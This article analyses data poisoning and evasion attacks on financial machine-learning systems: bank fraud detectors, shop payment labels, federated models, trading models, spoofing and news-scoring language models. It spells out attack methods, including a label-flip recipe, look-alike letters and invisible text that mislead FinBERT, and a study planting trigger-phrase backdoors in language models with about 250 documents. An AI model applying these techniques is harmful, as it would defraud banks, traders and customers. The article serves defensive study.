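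A simpler explanation is that the random forest and the active-learning system may have resisted the attack because they flagged more transfers of every kind. Without inside knowledge, the attacker took less from the models with higher false positive rates, and this order holds all the way down the table. The differences among the last four models are too small to mean much, but the random forest and the active-learning system flagged clearly more honest transfers than the rest. A fair comparison would require setting all the models to the same false positive rate first.

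All six detectors were also far stricter than the example bank's, which blocks 0.5% of legitimate payments. Paladini and colleagues point out that such strict detectors are the hardest case for an attacker. A bank that can't risk annoying one honest customer in twenty might lose more.

Chance also affects the results, since each is an average of only three runs. When Paladini and colleagues repeated the attacks with an added anomaly detector, which brought no consistent benefit, the change in average loss ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. They attribute this to the choice of victims. The fivefold gap between the random forest and the SVM is well outside that range, but the gap between the SVM and the neural network is within it.

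### Poisoning or plain evasion

Paladini and colleagues did not run the attack against a model that never retrained, so we can't tell from their loss figures how much the attacker gained from poisoning. The attacker would have stolen some of the money anyway, because the transfers were good enough to fool the original model.

Evasion alone may account for a large part of the attacker's success. Carminati, Polino and Zanero (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tested evasion without poisoning on two real bank datasets, and between 60% and 100% of the frauds got through. In the poisoning study, between 49% and 83% of the transfers got through when the attacker lacked full knowledge. The two studies used different detectors, so the ranges aren't directly comparable, but most such frauds can clearly pass without retraining.

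The amount stolen rose by an average of 21% to 128% a week, depending on the setting. This growth is the best evidence of poisoning, but it could have happened without it. The attacker's strategy was to try to steal more in every round, so the thefts would have grown against any model that kept accepting the transfers. The detectors also used features based on each customer's past transfers, including accepted frauds, so larger transfers could have come to look normal without any change in the model.

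The timing of the detections is ambiguous too. When the bank retrained every two weeks and the attacker lacked full knowledge, the median detection came within the first fourteen days in 34 of the 36 settings. Most detections therefore came before the bank had retrained on any of the frauds. Fewer detections later could mean that the model had become more lenient, or that the remaining victims were the ones whose habits were easiest to imitate. The same doubt applies to the countermeasure that Paladini and colleagues tested. It caught first attempts better than later ones, which they take as a sign that the model was already poisoned by then.

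Paladini and colleagues generally found no substantial difference between retraining weekly and every two weeks. This suggests that retraining didn't cause most of the losses, since more frequent retraining should then usually have increased them. The main exception was when the attacker had full knowledge of the neural network. Losses were then €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining and €461,355 to €555,422 with retraining every two weeks. Poisoning could explain this difference, but so could the extra rounds in which the attacker could raise the amounts.

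A better test would run the same attack against three copies of the bank. One would keep its original model, one would retrain on all the data, and one would retrain on the data without the accepted frauds. The difference between the last two would be the effect of poisoning. Both would need the same customer histories, or the comparison would mix up the two effects again.

My reading of the logic so far is that evasion probably did most of the work.

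Each accepted fraud shifts the model only slightly, and there were at most about 200. But nobody can express their effect as a percentage without the missing control.

### What the attack takes for granted

The attacker needs malware on each victim's device, both to watch past transfers and to send new ones in the victim's name. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) object to the same assumption in earlier evasion research. They doubt that such attacks can scale, because infecting a device and reading its payment history is much harder than stealing or cloning a card. They also note that a model update can make a fraudster's working pattern fail, so retraining can hurt the attacker as well. Their own attack, which is evasion rather than poisoning, learns by trial and error which card payments pass and doesn't need the customer's history.

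Even the attacker with "no knowledge" had an imitation model trained on about 588,000 transfers that customers of the same bank made in 2012 and 2013. Banks rarely release such data, and Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between the two datasets is a limitation.

The artificial frauds also make the bank's model easier to imitate. The bank's model and the attacker's copy were both trained mostly on frauds generated by the same procedure, so they probably miss similar frauds. A criminal with a different bank's data and different examples of fraud might build a much worse copy. It is also unclear how well the bank's detectors would have detected real frauds, which made up only about an eighth of their examples.

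The simulation's most generous assumption is that victims never complain, so a customer is protected only if the model flags a transfer. But the attacker who took €349,876 stole an average of €11,700 per victim, and the one with full knowledge stole up to €34,300 per victim. Many people would notice losses of that size within two months.

If the victim complains, the theft ends and the bank can relabel the transfer as fraud, which teaches the model to be stricter. The attack therefore works only if the victim overlooks each theft at least until the bank next retrains. This makes a bank that retrains on last week's undisputed payments more exposed than one that waits a month or two for complaints to come in.

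### Larger thefts in a follow-up thesis

In a 2021–22 Milan master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura ran a more capable attack on transfers from the same period. The attacker had a better imitation model and could also choose details such as the internet address and the recipient's account to fit the victim's habits. Ventura tested the attack on eight detectors and fifteen victims over eight weeks.

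An attacker with no knowledge of the system and a cautious strategy took between about €0.5 million and €1.8 million through transfers within Italy. With full knowledge, the highest total was €11.3 million, or about €1 million per victim in two months, since the detection percentages imply that eleven of the fifteen victims were in the domestic group. Few customers have that much in their account, and the average transfer in the data was about €1,800. The sums are better read as a measure of how much the model would have let through than as a forecast of a bank's losses.

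Transfers abroad earned the attacker far less because the detectors were more likely to flag them. Even with full knowledge and weekly retraining, the attacker took at most €518,874 from the four victims in that group, or about €130,000 each. The detectors evidently remained more likely to flag these transfers after eight weeks of retraining.

With full knowledge, the domestic losses were roughly four to six times as high under weekly retraining as under two-weekly retraining. Ventura explains this by a faster poisoning process. Simple arithmetic could explain much of it too. Weekly retraining gives the attacker eight rounds instead of four. If the amount stolen grows by a factor $g$ each round, eight rounds bring in

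$$\frac{g^8-1}{g^4-1} = g^4 + 1$$

times as much as four. An attacker who takes a third more each time would therefore steal about four times as much in eight rounds, even from a model that never changes.

Ventura's results also cast doubt on whether SVMs are especially weak. The SVM had the highest losses in the earlier study, but in Ventura's it had the lowest or nearly the lowest domestic losses in most settings. It flagged 17.7% of legitimate transfers there, while none of the other seven detectors flagged more than about 2%. In the earlier study, the SVM was the least strict of the six detectors, so a detector's strictness seems to matter at least as much as its type.

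Biarese tested further ways of preparing the transfers against five models that retrained every two weeks. Some of these methods use the slope of the imitation model's score to find changes that make a fraud look legitimate. Attacks using them stole far less money than the others even though a larger share of their transfers got through, so a high pass rate is a poor guide to the bank's losses.

### Orders paid late or in advance

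Online shops can have a similar loop, but there the fraudster may have more influence over the labels. The Finnish security company F-Secure described one in April 2021, based on research by Samuel Marchal. A shop's model predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. Paid orders are labeled legitimate, and unpaid ones are labeled fraud.

A fraudster can pay for an old order late, which changes its label from fraud to legitimate. The fraudster can also place and pay for harmless orders under the same name and address they will later use for fraud. If customer support staff act on complaints, the fraudster can also get them to change the label by claiming that the shop misjudged an order.

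Late payment is the more efficient of the two. Suppose a shop sends a type of order for manual review if more than a share $t$ of such orders turn out to be fraud. If there are $n$ past orders of this type and $F$ of them are labelled fraud, the fraudster can get below the limit by changing $F - tn$ labels. Adding good orders instead takes

$$\frac{F}{t} - n = \frac{F - tn}{t}$$

of them. With a 5% limit, one late payment is worth twenty new orders. For example, if 12 of 200 orders are labelled fraud, the fraudster needs two late payments or forty honest purchases. This assumes that the model scores the whole group alike, and the fraudster has to pay real money either way.

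F-Secure also compared how two types of model respond to poisoning, using 200 invented points with two features each rather than real orders. When the attacker tried to make the model worse overall, the accuracy of a logistic regression fell from 91.5% to 53%, while that of an SVM with a curved boundary fell from 95% to 81.5%.

The result was the opposite when the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one chosen point, which took 21 added points for the logistic regression but only 12 for the SVM. F-Secure calls this a backdoor, although the attack targets a single point rather than a pattern the attacker can reuse. A flexible model can change its output in one small area without changing it elsewhere, but moving a straight boundary affects many points at once, and the correctly labelled training data limits how far it moves.

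This agrees with Jagielski and colleagues, who found that larger models were generally easier to attack when the target was a group of similar people. A bank's complex model could therefore keep its good overall accuracy and still be easier for one fraudster to exploit than a simpler model. The numbers don't apply directly to a bank, because twelve added points are 5.7% of such a small training set, more than a hundred times the contamination rate in the Italian simulations.

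### When banks train a model together

Banks see different types of fraud, so they can gain from training a shared model. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), a federated model did better than any bank's own model and about as well as one trained on all the data in one place. Banks that had mostly seen one type of fraud also became good at recognising another.

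Wrong lessons can travel the same way. In the standard method, the server averages the banks' models, giving each bank $k$ a weight equal to its share of the data:

$$\theta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k.$$

If a fraudster gets 113 transfers past one of ten equally large banks, those transfers make up 0.024% of that bank's training data but only 0.0024% of the training data across all ten. A model shared by the ten banks would probably change very little, so sharing a model may even protect a bank against outsiders who attack only its customers.

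A dishonest member is more dangerous because it could exaggerate its update to offset the averaging. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) cites work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which a single malicious participant planted a backdoor that survived the averaging. The paper assumes that an attacker may control a meaningful fraction of the participants.

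*Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) considers a bank that sends random noise, corrupted numbers or a targeted backdoor. Noise would make the shared model worse for every bank, including the sender, so a backdoor would be more useful to a thief. Zeng and colleagues also describe attacks that push the model slightly in the same direction in every training round, so the changes add up, and others that imitate the statistics of honest updates.

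A licensed bank has little reason to sabotage a shared model that it uses itself, so a malicious update is more likely to come from a hacked bank or a corrupt employee. Whoever runs the server could try to reconstruct customers' data from a bank's update. If the scheme hides individual updates from the server to prevent this, the server can't easily check whether one of them is malicious.

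## How bad data changes what trading models do

A trading firm computes its labels from later prices, so an unreported theft can't corrupt them as it can in fraud detection. An attacker has to change the labels or prices the firm has stored, or the live information its models read, such as order books and news. Changing only the live information is evasion rather than poisoning, unless the firm later trains on it.

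### Flipping the labels that matter most

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, tested label flips on a model that decides whether to buy or sell Google shares. They had daily prices from 2006 to 2018, trained a small neural network on the years up to 2014, and kept the rest for testing. Each training row held thirty days of price changes, and its label depended on the price fourteen days later. The attack went like this:

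1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. Simulate its trade for every training row and rank the rows by profit.
3. Flip the labels of the least profitable 10%.
4. Train a new model on the result.

A row ranks at the bottom when the clean model trades the wrong way just before a large price move. Flipping the row's correct label marks that losing trade as correct, so a model trained on the flipped labels learns to repeat the most expensive mistakes.

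The clean model made a simulated profit of $2,748, and the poisoned one lost $915. Yet Gallagher and colleagues found only a minor drop in accuracy. They suggest that this is because accuracy counts every prediction equally, while profit depends on how far the price moves. If the model trades one share each time and trading is free, then

$$\text{profit} = \sum_i s_i\,|m_i|,$$

where $m_i$ is the price move after trade $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the model got the direction right and −1 if it got it wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 trades. In ninety of them the price moves by $10, and in the other ten it moves by $200:

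| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Small moves predicted correctly | 52 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Large moves predicted correctly | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 57% |
| Profit | $1,340 | −$240 |

Four wrong answers about large moves wipe out the profit, and accuracy falls by only three points.

Ten percent is a high contamination rate, at least 250 times the rates in the Italian bank simulations. It is especially high for a trading model because the patterns such models learn are weak. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, profitable price models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points. Suppose a stock rises 52% of the time after a certain pattern. If someone flips 2% of that pattern's labels from buy to sell, the pattern no longer predicts anything in the training data, and if they flip 4%,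 the model learns to sell when it should buy.

The experiment is weak evidence. It covers one stock and one test period, and the training set had only about 2,000 rows, so the attack changed about 200 labels. Google's share price roughly doubled between the end of 2014 and the end of 2017, so any change that made the model sell more often would probably have lost money.

Chance could also explain part of the result. Gallagher and colleagues report a test loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most, of 2.65 for the clean model and 5.8 for the poisoned one. But another clean model in the same paper had a loss of 4.95, and they attribute the difference to random starting weights. Chance alone can therefore change the loss by 2.3, compared with the 3.15 they attribute to poisoning. Training each version twenty times would separate the effect of poisoning from chance, and flipping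 a random 10% of labels would show how much the choice of rows matters.

The attacker also needs a copy of the model and a way to edit the stored labels, which Gallagher and colleagues consider plausible for a malicious employee or after a network breach. Since the labels are calculated from the prices, the firm would erase the flips if it recalculated the labels before each retraining, so a more durable attack would change the prices.

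### How one false price spreads through a forecast

An autoregressive model forecasts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last few values. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, use an example that looks back two days:

$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} - 0.6\,x_{t-2}.$$

You can read the values as distances from an average price, so a negative number means a price below average. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. Thursday's forecast needs a value for Wednesday, so the model uses its own forecast of 0.4, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1. The same method gives −0.74 for Friday.

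A false value for Monday or Tuesday therefore affects all three forecasts:

| Change to past values | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | −1 | −0.74 |
| Raise Monday by 1 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −0.53 |
| Lower Tuesday by 1 | −0.1 | −0.65 | −0.265 |

An attacker who can change past values by one unit in total can raise Friday's forecast most by lowering Tuesday's value. This raises the forecast by 0.475, more than twice as much as raising Monday's value would. But some attackers can only push values up. The paper gives the example of a trader who uses a store of a commodity to inflate the past figures that other traders feed into their models. That trader's best option would be to raise Monday's value.

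Alfeld and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. Let $\delta_j$ be the change to past value $j$, $\hat{t}_i(\delta)$ the resulting forecast for day $i$, $t_i$ the forecast the attacker wants, $w_i$ how much the attacker cares about that day, and $\beta$ the total budget. An attacker who can only raise values solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i w_i\big(\hat{t}_i(\delta)-t_i\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \delta_j \le \beta.$$

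Each forecast changes in proportion to the $\delta_j$, so standard software can find the best attack.

A test of the attack used US natural gas prices from 2014 and a model that forecast the next ten days from the previous five. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike by 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Each had a total budget of 0.1 and could only raise past values. The first attacker came very close to both spikes. The second achieved the later dip but largely missed the earlier one, which would have required lowering some past values.

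Alfeld and colleagues tested the optimal attack on 1,000 randomly generated models, and it clearly beat two cruder ones. One tried 100 random changes and kept the best, and the other optimised one past value at a time. When they tightened the limit on changes to the data in the gas example, the cruder attacks did about as well, so a tightly constrained attacker gains little from a more sophisticated method.

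The attacker has to know the model's weights, but can sometimes calculate them from the forecasts if the model is simple. Suppose an outsider sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and knows Tuesday's value and that the model looks back two days. The outsider can then solve two equations for the two weights. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) also covers an attacker who doesn't know the model and has to estimate it while steering the forecasts.

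All of these attacks leave the model unchanged, with weights of 0.5 and −0.6. Once the false values are more than two days old, new forecasts no longer depend on them. Alfeld and colleagues call these attacks data poisoning, and Zeng and colleagues list them among attacks on training, but they fit the definition of evasion better.

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to neural networks that trade on one-minute prices. The attacker tampers with the price feed by intercepting it or by controlling the broker that sends it. The attacker can't know future prices, so they prepare one small pattern of changes in advance and add it to whatever prices arrive. Nehemya and colleagues built these patterns from 120 samples taken over three days in January 2018. The patterns fooled three models on data from the following weeks, including when the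 attacker had no access to the target model.

### When false prices reach the training data

If the firm saves the false prices and trains on them, the damage outlasts the attack. Take a model that multiplies the last value by a single weight $\theta$. Least squares, the usual way to fit it, gives

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_t x_t\,x_{t-1}}{\sum_t x_{t-1}^2}.$$

For the series 4, 2, 1, $\theta$ is 0.5, since each value is half the one before. Changing the middle value from 2 to 3 raises $\theta$ to 0.6. Given a correct price of 10, the model then forecasts 6 instead of 5, and the error continues until someone retrains the model on correct data.

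That one false value spoiled both training rows, as the answer in the first and the input in the second. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate the best attack when rows share values like this. In its example, a company owner moves sales or costs from one quarter to another so that a buyer's model learns to forecast rising profits. This may even be legal. Alfeld and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

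The overlap also makes contamination rates ambiguous. With thirty-day rows like those in the Google experiment, one false price appears in about thirty rows. If there are 2,000 prices and about as many rows, one false price makes up 0.05% of the prices but affects about 1.5% of the rows.

The poisoning rate of a backdoor attack is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an attacker inserts an odd three-day price pattern at ten points in the stored history and alters later prices so that a rise seems to follow each time. A model that learns the connection will forecast a rise whenever the pattern returns. The ten patterns take up 30 of 2,000 prices, or 1.5%. Each pattern fits completely inside 28 thirty-day rows, so up to 14% of the rows contain a full pattern. If only one row per pattern also gets a false label, 0.5% of the labels are flipped. Any of these percentages could reasonably be called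 the poisoning rate.

To use such a backdoor, the attacker also has to make the pattern appear in live prices, either by trading or by tampering with the feed. In a busy market, other people's trades would keep interrupting it. A loan applicant can put an odd combination of details on a form much more easily than a trader can produce a particular pattern in Google's share price. This may be why backdoors seem a more natural threat elsewhere in finance. The financial examples that Zeng and colleagues collect involve credit approval, fraud screening and the images used to verify customers' identity.

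### Orders that nobody means to fill

Spoofing corrupts market data without any hacking. A trader places large orders intending to cancel them, so that other traders see demand or supply that doesn't exist. The practice is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated its effect on traders who learn from the order book, extending an earlier model by Wang and Wellman. Their market has one security and either 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Some ignore the order book. The others learn from the last few trades, and before bidding they estimate the chance that an offer to buy at price $P$ will succeed:

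$$f(P) = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures}}.$$

The successes are past purchases at $P$ or less, plus offers to sell at $P$ or less. The failures are offers to buy at $P$ or more that nobody accepted.

The spoofer places an order to buy 200 units just below the best price any other buyer is offering. Every other order is for a single unit, and the spoofer can cancel instantly, so nobody ever fills the fake order. To the learning traders, it looks like many buyers offered a decent price and failed to buy. If a trader had counted six successes and four failures at some lower price, it would have estimated a 60% chance of success. With 200 more failures, the estimate drops to about 3%, although a new order counts only partly until it has stood for a while. The trader then raises its bid because low bids seem unlikely to succeed.

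The spoofing reduced the learning traders' surplus by an average of 184 units in the smaller markets and 238 in the larger ones. Surplus is a trader's gain measured against what the security is worth to that trader. The traders who ignored the order book gained 19 and 40 units, partly because they could sell to the misled buyers at higher prices. These amounts are modest compared with the most that all traders together could have gained, which was about 18,400 units in the smaller markets and 43,500 in the larger ones. The learning traders lost about 1% and 0.5% of that.

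When Wang and colleagues let the traders change strategy in response, fewer learned from the order book, but some still did because it held enough useful information to be worth reading.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) also finds harm from fake orders in a larger simulated market, with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders who predict prices from the order book. The fast traders lost more as the fake orders grew, up to a limit. Small fake orders caused a smaller reaction and earned the spoofer less.

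Wang and colleagues class spoofing as evasion, meaning an attack at decision time. The distinction between evasion and poisoning hardly matters for their learning traders, who form new beliefs from a handful of recent trades each time they enter the market. Once the fake orders drop out of that memory, the traders recover. A firm that stores months of order-book data and trains a neural network on it would keep the fake orders much longer, and the network could learn that prices rise when large buy orders appear. The simulations don't measure this longer-lasting effect.

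### Poisoned text

Trading firms also use language models to read the news and judge whether it is good or bad for a company. These models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the open web. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) points out that often nobody checks this data by hand, so an attacker may only need to post something online to poison a model.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models, making them produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. This worked on every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it was trained on more than twenty times as much text.

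If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the contamination rate falls as the training set grows. For example, 250 documents are 0.025% of a million but only 0.00025% of 100 million. One likely reason so few are enough is that the trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so the clean documents contain nothing that contradicts the backdoor. Small segments of card payments are vulnerable for a similar reason.

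The experiment did not test financial tasks such as rating headlines or choosing trades, so it does not show how much money a backdoor could cost a trading firm. Gibberish is also easy to spot. An attacker would gain more from a model that rates one company's news slightly too favourably, and that backdoor might take more or fewer documents to create.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents also does not apply to models that learn from prices. A price history has no equivalent of a rare phrase that an attacker can reserve for the backdoor, because small price movements of every shape occur by chance. The result is more relevant to a firm that buys a general language model to read news, because the firm inherits whatever was in the developer's training data. If the firm then trains the model further on 10,000 headlines, 250 poisoned ones would make up 2.5% of them.

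### One day of altered headlines

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) gives loss figures for attacks on the news that an already trained model reads. The researchers built a trading system for ten large US stocks. One part forecasts each stock's price, and another uses FinBERT, a language model for financial text, to score headlines about the stock from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The system averages the scores over seven days and combines them with the price forecast. From February 2024 to April 2025, it turned a simulated $1 million into about $1.19 million, a return of 19.2%. With the price forecast alone, the return was 7.9%.

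In each simulation, Rizvani and colleagues altered only the headlines about one stock on one day, and they repeated this for every stock and day with news. They made two kinds of changes that a reader wouldn't notice. One replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so the system couldn't match the headline to the company. The other added invisible text about "losses and layoffs".

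This is evasion, because FinBERT itself never changes. The results were:

| | Look-alike letters | Invisible text |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in 14-month return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The average loss from look-alike letters is about $36,700 on the initial $1 million. The worst case, which involved headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024, erased most of the $192,000 profit. The paper's abstract describes these as losses of annual return, but the results cover the full 14 months.

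Some of the attacks helped the victim. Using look-alike letters in Nvidia headlines on 29 February 2024, a day after the worst case, raised the return by 4.6 points.

One day of false news about one stock in ten costs a surprising amount over 14 months. On 1 August 2024, for example, invisible text moved the average score of nine Nvidia headlines from 0.50 to −0.89. This lowers the seven-day average by only 0.2, but the system then makes a different trade, which changes how much money it has for its next trades. It may never return to the trades it would otherwise have made.

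Any small disturbance could have done the same, including an honest reporting error. In Rizvani and colleagues' averages, the losses far outweighed the gains, so the attacks did more than add random variation. Still, the original path might have been so lucky that almost any disturbance would make it worse. Rerunning the simulation with one day's scores changed at random would show how much of the loss is due to the false content.

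Rizvani and colleagues also tried nine other language models. OpenAI's o3 recognised the Cyrillic letters and was the least affected, with an average change of 0.5 points in either direction, while models built for finance were among the most affected. But these comparisons look unreliable. For all nine models, the share of days on which the look-alike letters affected trading equals the drop in how often the model matched headlines to the right company, to one decimal place. Separate measurements of two different quantities would be unlikely to agree nine times, so one set of numbers may have been copied or derived from the other. The FinBERT results therefore deserve more weight.

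### What limits the attacker

Market noise protects trading models against crude attacks, but not against carefully designed ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* tests models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. Adding random orders worth more than $2 million lowered their accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. Carefully chosen orders worth about $24,000 cut the accuracy of one model for Ford shares from 36.6% to 7.2%.

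That second attack assumes that the attacker knows the model and can see the whole minute of market data before placing the first order. The paper calls this entirely unrealistic. A more practical version prepares one pattern of orders in advance and uses it whatever the market does. It reversed about 10% to 40% of the Ford predictions it targeted, all of which had been correct. Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares cost twenty times as much as Ford's and traded less often, so even one extra share was a relatively large change.

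If an attacker moves a price by buying or selling, other investors may move it back, as Gallagher and colleagues note. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated this effect on spoofing by adding a market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell. When the market maker's offers were plentiful and close to the security's true value, spoofing earned much less and did less harm.

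The market maker's genuine offers to sell gave the learning traders evidence that low bids could succeed, which partly cancelled out the effect of the fake order. The offers also undercut the spoofer, who needs to sell at an inflated price to make a profit. In the most liquid market, the spoofer did best by asking only 10 price steps above the estimated value, compared with 140 in the least liquid one.

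Spoofers also risk someone accepting their fake orders. Wang and colleagues ruled out this risk by making their spoofer infinitely fast, but Gu and colleagues allowed for it. A spoofer who updated orders about three times as often as a slower one earned 13% to 35% more, partly because fewer fake orders went through. A spoofer who sold too cheaply often left the learning traders better off than before.

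Using several sources of data limits the damage from any one of them. In Rizvani and colleagues' system, a single day of false news can shift the seven-day average by at most two-sevenths of a point on the scale from −1 to 1, and it doesn't affect the price forecast. But the average loss of more than three points shows that the protection is only partial. Firms may also share a source, so an error at one provider could reach many of them at once. In Rizvani and colleagues' survey of 27 people who work in financial technology, 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news for trading models.

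Even a successful attack may not make the attacker money. If a poisoned model sells a stock too cheaply, the gain goes to whoever buys it. To profit, the attacker has to predict the mistake and take the other side of the trade before other traders do. An attacker who only wants the firm to lose money doesn't need to trade at all.

Most of these limits apply only to attacks through the public market. If an attacker edits the firm's private copy of the data, other traders can't correct the false price because they never see it, and the attacker doesn't have to risk money in the market. Extra data sources don't help against flipped labels either, because the model learns the wrong answer however good its inputs are.

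## What false positives and missed fraud cost

A bad trading model loses money directly. With a fraud model, a bank has to assign a cost to false positives and missed frauds before it can work out how much poisoning has cost.

### A formula for the cost

Let $N_L$ be the number of legitimate payments in a period, $N_F$ the number of frauds, $c_{FP}$ the cost of one false positive and $c_{FN}$ the loss from one missed fraud. Then

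$$\text{cost} = N_L \times \text{false positive rate} \times c_{FP} + N_F \times (1-\text{recall}) \times c_{FN} + \text{review cost}.$$

Suppose the example bank loses $5 on each false positive and $95 on each missed fraud, and blocks payments without human review. Its 49,950 false positives then cost $249,750 per period and its 2,000 missed frauds cost $190,000, for a total of $439,750.

The two unit costs also determine the best threshold. If a payment has a fraud probability of $s$, blocking it costs an average of $(1-s)\,c_{FP}$ and approving it costs an average of $s\,c_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

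$$s > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

With costs of $5 and $95, this rule gives the bank's 5% threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the rule to Elkan. It also describes an alternative, which is to try many thresholds on past data and keep the one that costs the least.

The rule only works if the scores are accurate probabilities. In the poisoned segment of ticket sellers, the model gives payments a score of 5.1% when their true fraud probability is 0.1%. On average, blocking such a payment costs about $5, while approving it would cost less than 10 cents. Testing thresholds on past data doesn't help if that data contains the same wrong labels.

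### The price of one blocked segment

In that example, 1,000 wrong fraud labels made the bank block all 20,000 payments in the segment. The block stops 20 frauds worth $1,900 in total, but it also declines 19,980 legitimate payments, which costs about $100,000 per period.

But the clean model already caught about 16 of those frauds and wrongly declined about 100 of the legitimate payments. The poisoning therefore adds about $99,400 in false-positive costs and saves only $380, which raises the bank's total cost by 23%, to about $538,800.

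Poisoning that hides fraud can do the same damage with far fewer mistakes, because one missed fraud costs as much as 19 false positives. About 1,040 extra missed frauds would cost the bank as much as the blocked segment and would lower the model's recall from 80% to about 70%.

The $5 matters a great deal. If the threshold stays at 5%, the net damage from the blocked segment is about $19,500 when a false positive costs $1, and about $994,000 when it costs $50. But a bank with those costs should also choose a different threshold, which changes the number of wrong labels needed to block the segment:

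| Cost per false positive | Best threshold | Wrong labels needed | Cost of wrongful declines | Cost per wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.0% | 190 | $20,000 | $106 |
| $5 | 5.0% | 980 | $100,000 | $102 |
| $50 | 34.5% | 6,900 | $1,000,000 | $145 |

At $50, the original 1,000 labels would not block the whole segment. At $1, fewer than 200 would be enough, but each decline would do little harm. These effects largely cancel out. If $t$ is the threshold and $q$ the segment's true fraud rate, each wrong label costs the bank about

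$$\frac{c_{FP}}{t-q},$$

which is close to $c_{FP}+c_{FN}$ when $q$ is much smaller than $t$. A bank that isn't sure what a false positive costs can therefore still roughly estimate the harm from each well-placed wrong label.

### What one false positive costs

Few researchers have tried to estimate what false positives cost. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) did so in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, using 1.85 million card payments from the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank's existing system wrongly flagged 289,124 of them, at an estimated cost of €319,422, or about €1.10 per false positive.

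Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the declined sales would go through on a second try. For the rest, the bank would lose its interchange fee, which the merchant's bank pays to the cardholder's bank and which they put at 1.75% of the price. The average flagged payment was about €126, so

$$€126 \times 0.5 \times 1.75\% \approx €1.10.$$

Both assumptions are doubtful. Wedge and colleagues didn't measure how many customers tried again, and EU law caps the fee at 0.3% for consumer credit cards, which would reduce the €1.10 to about €0.19. But their estimate also leaves out phone calls, complaints and customers who stop using the card.

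The assumption about second tries is especially doubtful for a poisoned segment. A customer who retries the same card at the same shop will probably be declined again. If every sale on the bank's card fails, the bank loses about €2.20 per decline instead of €1.10. The shop can keep the sale if the customer has a card from another bank. If half the customers give up, a shop with a 10% profit margin loses about €6.30 per decline, so the bank's error could cost merchants more than it costs the bank.

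Losing customers could easily cost more than the lost fees. *False Dichotomy* (Davie, 2020) reports research by the payment technology company Fiserv on 20 million US debit cardholders. About 20% stopped using a card after more than one false decline within six months, and average monthly spending per card fell by 15%. Davie works for Fiserv, which sells fraud controls.

The false declines may not have caused all of the drop in spending. According to American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines*, cards with two or more false declines started with average spending of $2,100 a month, compared with about $850 for cards with none. People who use a card heavily have more chances to be declined. Some may have been travelling or making unusually large purchases, and would have spent less afterwards anyway.

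If the declines caused the whole 15% drop, a card with $2,100 of monthly spending would lose $315 a month, or $1,890 over six months. At a fee of 1.75%, the bank would lose about $33 in fees, far more than the €1.10 for a single sale. A bank could measure the effect properly by approving a random sample of borderline payments and comparing those customers' later card use with that of declined customers.

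Customers' statements about false declines are less reliable evidence than their behavior. In a survey by the research firm Javelin, 39% of cardholders who had a payment wrongly declined said they had abandoned the card. But FICO, which also sells fraud detection, found in its *Survey* that just over 60% of UK consumers stayed positive or neutral about their provider after a decline.

**Reviewing alerts** takes staff time, but published costs are hard to find. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for payments by AI agents, assumes $1 per review and also tries values from $0.10 to $5. At $1 each, reviewing every flagged payment would add $57,950 to the example bank's normal costs, and the poisoned segment would add nearly $20,000 more. Reviews could save some of the wrongly declined sales, but only if investigators reached customers before they gave up.

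Reviewing very small payments isn't worth the cost. In the benchmark, the median payment is $0.007, so a $1 review costs about 143 times as much as the payment. When the typical payment is above about 50 cents, missed fraud becomes the larger cost.

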